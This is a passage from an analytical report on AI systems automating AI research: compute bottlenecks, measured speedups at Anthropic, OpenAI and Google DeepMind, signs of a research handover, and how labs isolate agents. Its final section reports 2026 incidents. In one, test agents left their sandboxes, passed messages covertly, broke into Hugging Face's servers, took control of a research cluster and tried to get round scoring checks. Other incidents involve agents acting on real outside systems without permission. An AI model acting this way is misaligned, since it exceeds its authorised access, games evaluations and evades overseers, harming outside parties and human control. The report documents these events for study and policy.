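| 0.5 | 1.8 | Just under 2 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No ceiling |

The ceiling rises steeply as σ gets close to 1. At σ = 0.9 it is 512, so a small error in estimating σ can change the estimated speedup from modest to enormous.

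A ceiling also doesn't rule out a dangerous takeoff. If research became 16 times as fast and then stayed at that speed, AI companies would still do 16 years' worth of research in a year.

A large company has an advantage whatever σ is, because AI labour needs chips too. With the same software and 1,000 times as many chips as the small team, it can run 1,000 times as many AI researchers and give them 1,000 times as much compute for experiments. By the formula, it has 1,000 times the research output. Its lead in progress would be smaller, since researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. If progress rose only with the square root of research output, the company would advance about 32 times as fast as the small team. The value of σ determines how far either of them could speed up through better software alone.

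### When better software speeds itself up

A second condition for a software intelligence explosion is that each doubling of cumulative research input must more than double software quality. Otherwise, new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

Call the number of doublings r. If AI does all the research, compute doesn't hold it back, and extra researchers don't get in each other's way, each doubling of software quality takes

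2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, and ten of them, a thousandfold improvement, take about 20 months. With r = 1 they all take six months, so ten take five years. With r = 0.5 each takes twice as long as the last, and ten would take more than 500 years.

Tom Davidson, who described this threshold in a 2023 report, put the chance that software alone would cross it at about 65 per cent. He guessed that progress would then speed up until software was a hundred to a thousand times more efficient, before returns got worse. Forethought, for which he has since written on the subject, puts the chance at 50 per cent.

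The second condition gets stricter if compute is hard to replace. At σ = 1, with a = 0.5, doubling AI labour raises research output by only about 41 per cent, so r would have to exceed 2. Below σ = 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find this fairly implausible, and historical studies of software progress don't support it.

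### What the companies' past choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how AI companies had divided their money between people and chips. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During that time, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by buying a great deal more compute per employee, the two inputs can easily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 on this basis, so there would be no ceiling.

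They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A company with ten times as much research compute can't run any more full-size experiments if its models are also ten times larger. Leading models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

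The same 27 observations suggest either that labour can easily make up for missing compute or that it can't do so at all. Which conclusion is right depends on whether research on large models needs tests near full size.

The second estimate also depends on the ratio of research spending to training spending, for which the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu took one reported figure, that OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was a third of its training spending, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of full-size tests a company could afford never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Later work by Denain and Wu estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for all its other research as for its final training runs. An error in the ratio that stayed the same every year would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio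 over the decade would.

AI researchers might also learn more from each small test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a team that can predict full-size results from tests a thousandth of the size can run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-size test. Their conclusions don't change if this skill stays constant. But if AI systems kept getting better at it, the number of useful experiments would keep rising with no new chips. Whitfill and Wu assume AI contributed no research labour before 2025, so data from those years can't be used to measure this effect.

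### METR's threshold

In July 2026, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. It asks whether AI's own progress is now speeding up enough to sustain itself, and avoids having to choose a value for σ. The condition is

return to research × e × response of AI's ability > 1

where e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI.

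The paper sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It sets the last term at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, with each point raising it by about 15 per cent.

By a rough calculation, the actual gain has been about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released along with its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic staff have estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no help in February 2025, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

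The fourfold figure is probably too high, and research needs more than staff time, so the true gain per point may have been well below 9 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues also think recent improvements in AI have helped researchers more than earlier ones did, and the average over 16 points could hide this.

The threshold is uncertain too. The paper mentions another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. That change alone lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. The comparison between 15 and 9 is therefore unreliable.

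METR researchers Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) list shortages of data, training compute and experiments among the things that could make an acceleration fizzle out. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because METR's calculation concerns AI that helps human researchers today, while Davidson and Forethought judged what would happen once AI could replace them. The self-improvement loop could be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough later.

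Some models also leave out the compute problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyses how AI could take over research tasks from people. It distinguishes running more AI researchers on the same chips from enabling them to do tasks that only people could do before. Either kind of progress can help, but the paper deliberately omits shortages of compute for experiments or training. An intelligence explosion that the model predicts could therefore still stall if research needs larger and larger experiments.

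There is a real disagreement over whether better algorithms are useful without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI's ability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two. With T fixed at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A again, to 1,000, adds nothing. In such a world, an AI on a small machine could make brilliant discoveries and have no way to use them.

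But companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. They had more chips every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that suited small runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI with a fixed amount of compute might look for different algorithms and make better use of the chips it had, as university researchers already do to some extent. We can't tell from the historical record how far that would go, because the organisations with the most researchers have never had to work with a fixed number of chips.

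### What agents have done with small experiments

AI agents can already make rapid progress on small research problems that have a clear score. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

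The same agents couldn't make a company's main training runs 52 times as fast in this way. Such a large gain requires very inefficient starting code. Denain and Wu assume that the Chinese companies' main training runs used 15 to 35 per cent of what their chips could theoretically do, so even perfect code would make those runs only about three to seven times as fast, unless somebody found a method that needed fewer calculations.

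Speeding up one part of the work also helps less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If two steps each take half the time and an AI makes one of them instantaneous, the whole job goes only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which AI progress speeds up for a while and is then held back by the steps that AI isn't good at improving.

Anthropic's second experiment was closer to real research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents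 closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

The work was cheap, costing about as much as renting one H100 for a year at $2 an hour, a common price, or roughly $17,500 in total. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A group with only a small machine might never have discovered the transfer problem, because it couldn't have run the larger test.

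Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms. In 2025, its discoveries cut the training time of a large language model by 1 per cent. This is a much smaller gain than 52 times, but it was on the kind of training that leading companies do.

Agents also seem to run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model whose training people compete to speed up. Interviews with contributors suggested that human labour costs around $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on running the AI and on chips for its experiments. METR's *Notes* also describe an earlier study of what people and agents each contributed to the competition.

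At $2 an hour, $2,000 would rent a single H100 for six weeks, so almost anybody could have afforded the search itself. If agents get stuck that early, running a small machine for longer wouldn't help much. But the agents' results came from a single run, and stronger models might not get stuck in the same place. The Decoder noted that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends.

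The experiments in these tests were small, but Anthropic had trained Claude, which did the research, on large clusters. The $18,000 doesn't include the cost of that training. Somebody with a small machine could avoid that cost by downloading a model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best downloadable models that could run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models, by several measures. If that remained true, an AI about as good as Mythos Preview was in April 2026 would run on a home computer by about April 2027. The home computer would be running only one researcher, though, and a company could have hundreds of thousands of better ones by then.

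### How much hardware is likely to be enough

Spending by MiniMax and Z.ai suggests how much computing power a smaller company needs. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. At $2 per chip per hour, MiniMax's budget would run about 8,000 chips all year, and Z.ai's about 12,000. Both companies could learn from the leaders' published work, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Even so, both spent several times as much on other research compute as on their final training runs.

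Epoch AI doubts that copying a rival's ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day its rival released it might need three months to train a model with it, while the rival moved further ahead.

The table compares four amounts of hardware. It assumes that developing a model takes ten times as many calculations as its final training run, roughly the ratio between OpenAI's spending on the two in 2024. The language model is the size of GPT-4, and the new kind of AI needs a thousandth as much compute, as Byrnes expects. The largest amount of hardware is half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, about the share it used for research. The table also assumes that the chips run at the same speeds as in the earlier table of Byrnes's training times and share the work with no loss of efficiency.

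| Hardware | Time to develop a language model the size of GPT-4 | Time to develop Byrnes's new kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | About 63,000 years | About 63 years |
| 32 H100s | About 500 years | About 6 months |
| 8,000 H100s | About 2 years | About 17 hours |
| 870,000 H100s | About a week | About 10 minutes |

For language models, the evidence suggests that self-improvement would happen in data centres. A group would probably need thousands of chips to develop its own models and hundreds of thousands to lead, whether the chips were in one building or connected over the internet. The largest training runs since GPT-4 have needed more computing power than it did. A small team could still download someone else's model and improve how it works or train it further, but nothing so far suggests that this would lead to runaway improvement.

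Better algorithms will reduce the computing power needed, but probably not fast enough for a small team to catch up. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a company with 870,000 chips is about nine years ahead of a team with 32, or about eleven months ahead if AI makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast.

Companies can also sell what they develop and use the revenue to buy more chips. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year before, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That was more than it spent in the whole first half. A secret project with no customers would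 have to pay for its chips some other way.

A new kind of algorithm could change the conclusion about small machines. If training took as little compute as Byrnes expects, 32 chips could finish a full run in about 18 days, so a small team could test its ideas at full size without having to guess whether results would transfer to a model thousands of times larger. On one gaming card, which Byrnes guesses might be enough, the experiments needed to invent such an AI would take decades unless there were very few of them. A few dozen chips would be a much more realistic minimum.

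Large companies would still have the advantage once they knew about the algorithm. In an hour, a company with 870,000 chips could try as many full-size variations as the 32-chip team could in three years. The extra chips would make little difference only if the research needed very few experiments.

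## How much of AI research AI systems now run

The companies with the largest clusters already leave much of their research to AI, but far more at some steps than at others. The work includes choosing a problem, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, judging the result, and approving changes to the company's software and main training runs. The table shows roughly how AI systems and people divided this work at the leading companies in late 2026.

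| Step | What AI systems did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Suggested ideas, but did very little high-level planning | Set the research priorities |
| Designing experiments | Designed whole experiments once someone had set the problem and the scoring | Came up with most of the important ideas |
| Writing code | Wrote most of it | Gave instructions and corrected mistakes |
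| Running it | Ran experiments, monitored training and tracked down faults | Stepped in when the AI got stuck |
| Judging results | Measured and analysed them | Decided which to trust and pursue |
| Approving changes | Checked code for bugs | Reviewed code, and decided what to scale up, pause or release |

The companies publish different figures, so the evidence for each row comes mostly from one or two of them.

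### Writing and running code

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes didn't save four years of work.

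Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. He assumed that each line was as good as before and no wordier. Every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. A simple model of this kind treats research output as

C^w × M^(1 − w)

where C is the amount of code, M is everything else a researcher does, such as reading and thinking, and w is the weight of code in the total. If C rises eightfold and M stays the same, output rises 2.8 times when w is a half and doubles when w is a third. When w is a fifth, it rises only 1.5 times, so the answer depends heavily on how much of research consists of writing code.

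Surveys of how much AI helps people give equally rough answers. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR saw reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human research labour. Before June, they had worked fewer hours in total than people. These figures measure how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. But agents do seem to have almost completely taken over the job of helping researchers find out why an experiment won't run. Several teams that used to hold office hours for this saw fewer visitors in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

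Agents need more help with longer tasks. In the six months before OpenAI published these figures in September, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

### How long AI can work alone

OpenAI published newer figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

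Models look more capable on METR's tests. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mostly software tasks, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

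*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmark tests greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. For the length of task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time at the start of September 2026, an extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gaps shrank to 33 and 41 times. He also discusses objections, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

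In OpenAI's results, agents finished 46 per cent of tasks that were at least two hours long. That is more than their 80 per cent success rate on 12-minute steps would suggest, because an agent whose steps failed independently would get through ten of them only 11 per cent of the time. Either the agents correct many of their own mistakes along the way, or they fail at certain kinds of task and do well at the rest. In both cases, a company can get a lot of useful work out of them as long as somebody checks the results.

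### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make the small decisions that guide an investigation. It took 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

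Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these results don't show that Claude had better judgement than the researchers. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If every choice belonged to one of these two groups, Mythos Preview would win more often than the researchers overall only if fewer than about a third of their choices were strong. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is the more useful finding, because both models were tested on the same moments.

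METR's November tests included harder questions of judgement. In one, models had to design new ways of testing AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Reed's point that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, whereas it can take months to tell whether a research direction was good. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

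OpenAI's agents did more of every kind of research work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of what they wrote. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It suggests AI could eventually learn these skills too, as it learned to explain why a joke is funny. Even if it never does, Anthropic expects research to keep speeding up, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. People could then spend their time on the few decisions that need them and direct far more work than before.

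People still approve changes to Anthropic's code, but they can't keep up with the amount Claude writes, which gives the company a reason to let AI approve more of the changes. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot website.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

The best outside evidence on whether this makes AI improve faster comes from a METR team that worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had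 between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's models had gained as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because the scores understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later gains look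 too large.

The evidence for a lasting speedup also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise the same pace as before. The unreleased models make that interpretation much less plausible. The size of the speedup also surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

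METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speedup by October 2026, which is very different from AI doing 80 per cent of the research. If progress doubled from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and the rate would still have risen to 1.2 without AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

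Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In a simplified example, training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress. If the total doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple what they did before. If research output is K^0.5 × L^0.5, where K is chips for experiments and L is labour, tripling output without more chips takes nine times as much labour.

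Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Cotra's calculation depends on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ were 0.5 instead of 1, even unlimited labour could only double research output, so AI labour alone couldn't have tripled algorithmic progress. METR's estimate, if correct, is some evidence that compute doesn't limit research that tightly, unless Anthropic also had many more chips for experiments than its usual growth would have given it.

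### What outsiders can check

Much of METR's evidence is not public, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

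METR's earlier reviews are some evidence that it doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic tells it. In May 2026, METR criticised a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and poorly worded to be much evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

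In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures and concluded that the public report had understated what was happening.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra describes as AI doubling the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks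 METR's findings show that it already has.

### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not significantly sped up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

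Google's 88 per cent doesn't conflict with Anthropic's figure of 80 per cent for code written by Claude, because an AI could write every line of a change and still need an engineer to point out that it was solving the wrong problem. Google's figure is more informative about control because it counts how often people had to get involved. It suggests that about 12 per cent of changes went through without human steering, but these could have been small or routine.

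The two companies disagree about speed. Anthropic's models may help more with research, or METR may have compared its recent progress with an unusually slow period. On 29 November, The News International published remarks by Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, who said recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI could help a great deal without raising the growth rate if it only made up for research getting harder. Still, the October report was based on measurements over time, so it is better evidence than a general remark in an interview, unless something changed in between.

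### What the companies expect next

Anthropic thinks the most likely next step is for people to keep setting directions while AI does most of the development work. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic doesn't expect everything to speed up equally, because the slowest steps limit the rest. Human reviewers are in short supply, and Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

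Anthropic describes a third future besides this one and the one in which AI systems develop their own successors. In the third, progress stalls while today's AI spreads through the economy. Progress could stall because AI needs a new idea to acquire research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this future unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off.

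OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Humans would still supervise it, but Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Choosing research questions is the part of research that AI does least today, so this would be a much bigger change than having AI write the code that humans still write.

Some people expect it sooner. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research there will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that a trend measured while people were in charge will continue as AI takes over the decisions it is worst at.

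### What would mark a handover

AI research at these companies is already recursive in that each model helps build the next. But people still choose the problems, decide which results to pursue and approve the large training runs. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In late 2026, AI research was mostly people directing much faster tools, with AI making more and more of the small decisions.

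Raising AI's share of the code from 80 to 99 per cent, or doubling the speed of research again, wouldn't by itself mean that AI ran the research. AI could make research ten times faster while people still chose every problem.

The clearest sign of a handover of research to AI systems would be AI systems dividing a company's compute among experiments without anyone's approval. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so whoever distributes the chips largely determines which ideas get tried. At OpenAI, people were still distributing them in August 2026. When the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, it found that the number of chips assigned to Astra fell by 59 per cent in a week. Most of that capacity moved to other models, and colleagues reported that researchers had found other uses for it.

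The amount of compute matters as well, and the figure to watch is the share that AI allocates. In Anthropic's small experiment on supervising stronger models, agents already decided how to spend about $18,000 of compute, which is about 0.0002 per cent of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. A company might let AI allocate 1 per cent of its research chips, then 10 per cent, then most of them.

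Human approval could also become a formality. If AI systems proposed 1,000 experiments a day, one person working an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds to consider each. A company could track how long people spend on these decisions and how often they reject or change a proposal. If people almost never rejected or changed one, AI would be making the decisions in practice, although a low rejection rate could also mean the proposals were good.

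Researchers could test how much they still influence the work by giving no directions for a while and measuring how much progress slows. In the *AI 2027* scenario, doing this at OpenBrain in June 2027 would halve the rate of progress. A much smaller slowdown would suggest that people no longer had much influence over the research. The test might have to last months, because a bad choice of direction can take that long to show.

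Outsiders would have trouble seeing most of these signs. Faster gains on benchmarks could come from AI systems running the research or from people with better tools. Allocation decisions and rejected proposals appear only in a company's own records, and even METR's unusual access had limits. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and making its models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. But OpenAI has published a breakdown of what its agents work on, and if it keeps publishing one, a sharp rise in high-level planning would show up there.

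## Whether self-improvement would stay on the company's machines

An AI system running in a company's data centre needs only a connection to act on computers elsewhere. In 2026, AI agents at several organisations acted on outside computers without permission. Moving elsewhere and continuing to improve would be much harder, because the system would have to get a very large file out of the data centre and would then need a lot of chips. How much harder depends on how the company has isolated its machines and how much hardware the improvement needs.

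### How companies isolate AI systems

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually sit on different machines from the ones its agents work on. To run a program or edit a file, an agent sends the instruction to a sandbox, a virtual computer that limits what the agent can affect. An agent that gets out of its sandbox can reach other computers, but this doesn't move the model's weights.

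A sandbox restricts one task, but everything around it may still be online. A company can limit the traffic leaving a whole cluster, for example by allowing connections only to approved addresses or capping how much data can leave each hour. An air gap removes the connection to outside networks.

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights, based on who might try to steal them.

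| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND recommended working towards completely isolated networks for training and research on the most sensitive model weights. But its security scale measures protection against thieves, and an AI agent is more like an insider because it already works on the company's computers. A company could be good at keeping hackers out while giving its own agents far too much access.

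Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its statement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude 4 You*, described measures that make the weights harder to steal, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new monitor that blocks any agent action resembling an attempt to escape a test environment. The company had also searched the records of recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside systems, but it did find that models had exploited sandboxes that staff had set up wrongly.

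After the incident described below, OpenAI said it was building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and tightening control over who can use the weights. It wants to prevent any single breach from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. Both companies' measures fall far short of air-gapping a whole research cluster.

An air gap would slow research. OpenAI had disabled internet access for some of its tests, but the agents still needed to install software, so it let them use an internal library that could download packages from the internet. Behind an air gap, staff would have to carry the packages in. Suppose a typical agent task takes two hours, one task in ten needs something from outside, and the wait for the next delivery averages twelve hours. The average task then takes 3.2 hours, or 60 per cent longer. Agents could work on other things while they waited,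 so the company would lose less time than that, but people would also have to check every delivery.

Companies have already accepted some delays for security. OpenAI paused part of its training after the summer's incident, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved teams to security work and let each team return only after it met certain conditions. Axios adds that neither company is stopping.

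### What agents did in 2026

The incidents began in different ways. In some, the agents had internet access because somebody wanted them to have it.

| Incident | Was the internet connection intended? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | No | OpenAI's security monitoring, 11 days after the agents had got back online |
| Agents use a German wiki as a message board | Yes, with restrictions | Outside researchers |
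| Agents in a UK government test target real people | Yes | The testers' security monitoring, after three days |
| Claude breaks into real systems during cybersecurity tests | No, a misunderstanding left it on | Anthropic |
| Claude works around restrictions on real websites | Yes | Anthropic |

The most serious of these happened in July, while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but found ways to leave each other messages and get onto the internet. Agents that were stuck went looking for the answers. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They then returned to OpenAI's networks and gained full control of a research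 cluster.

Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the message board from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt was one of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages. The agents divided up the work, and some set aside their own problems to gather passwords and access for the group. Others read the board and refused to take part. One agent hesitated over an action it recognised as unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

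No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already found a way to cheat but believed the scoring would reject it, so they spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents first got online in late May, and one of the company's teams noticed some of this at the time, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. When they rebuilt the affected service, they unknowingly wiped the message board, and the agents made another within days.

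The tests also ran without many of the protections in OpenAI's products. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests dropped by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the company said this after studying the incident closely, and something nobody had seen before would be harder to catch.

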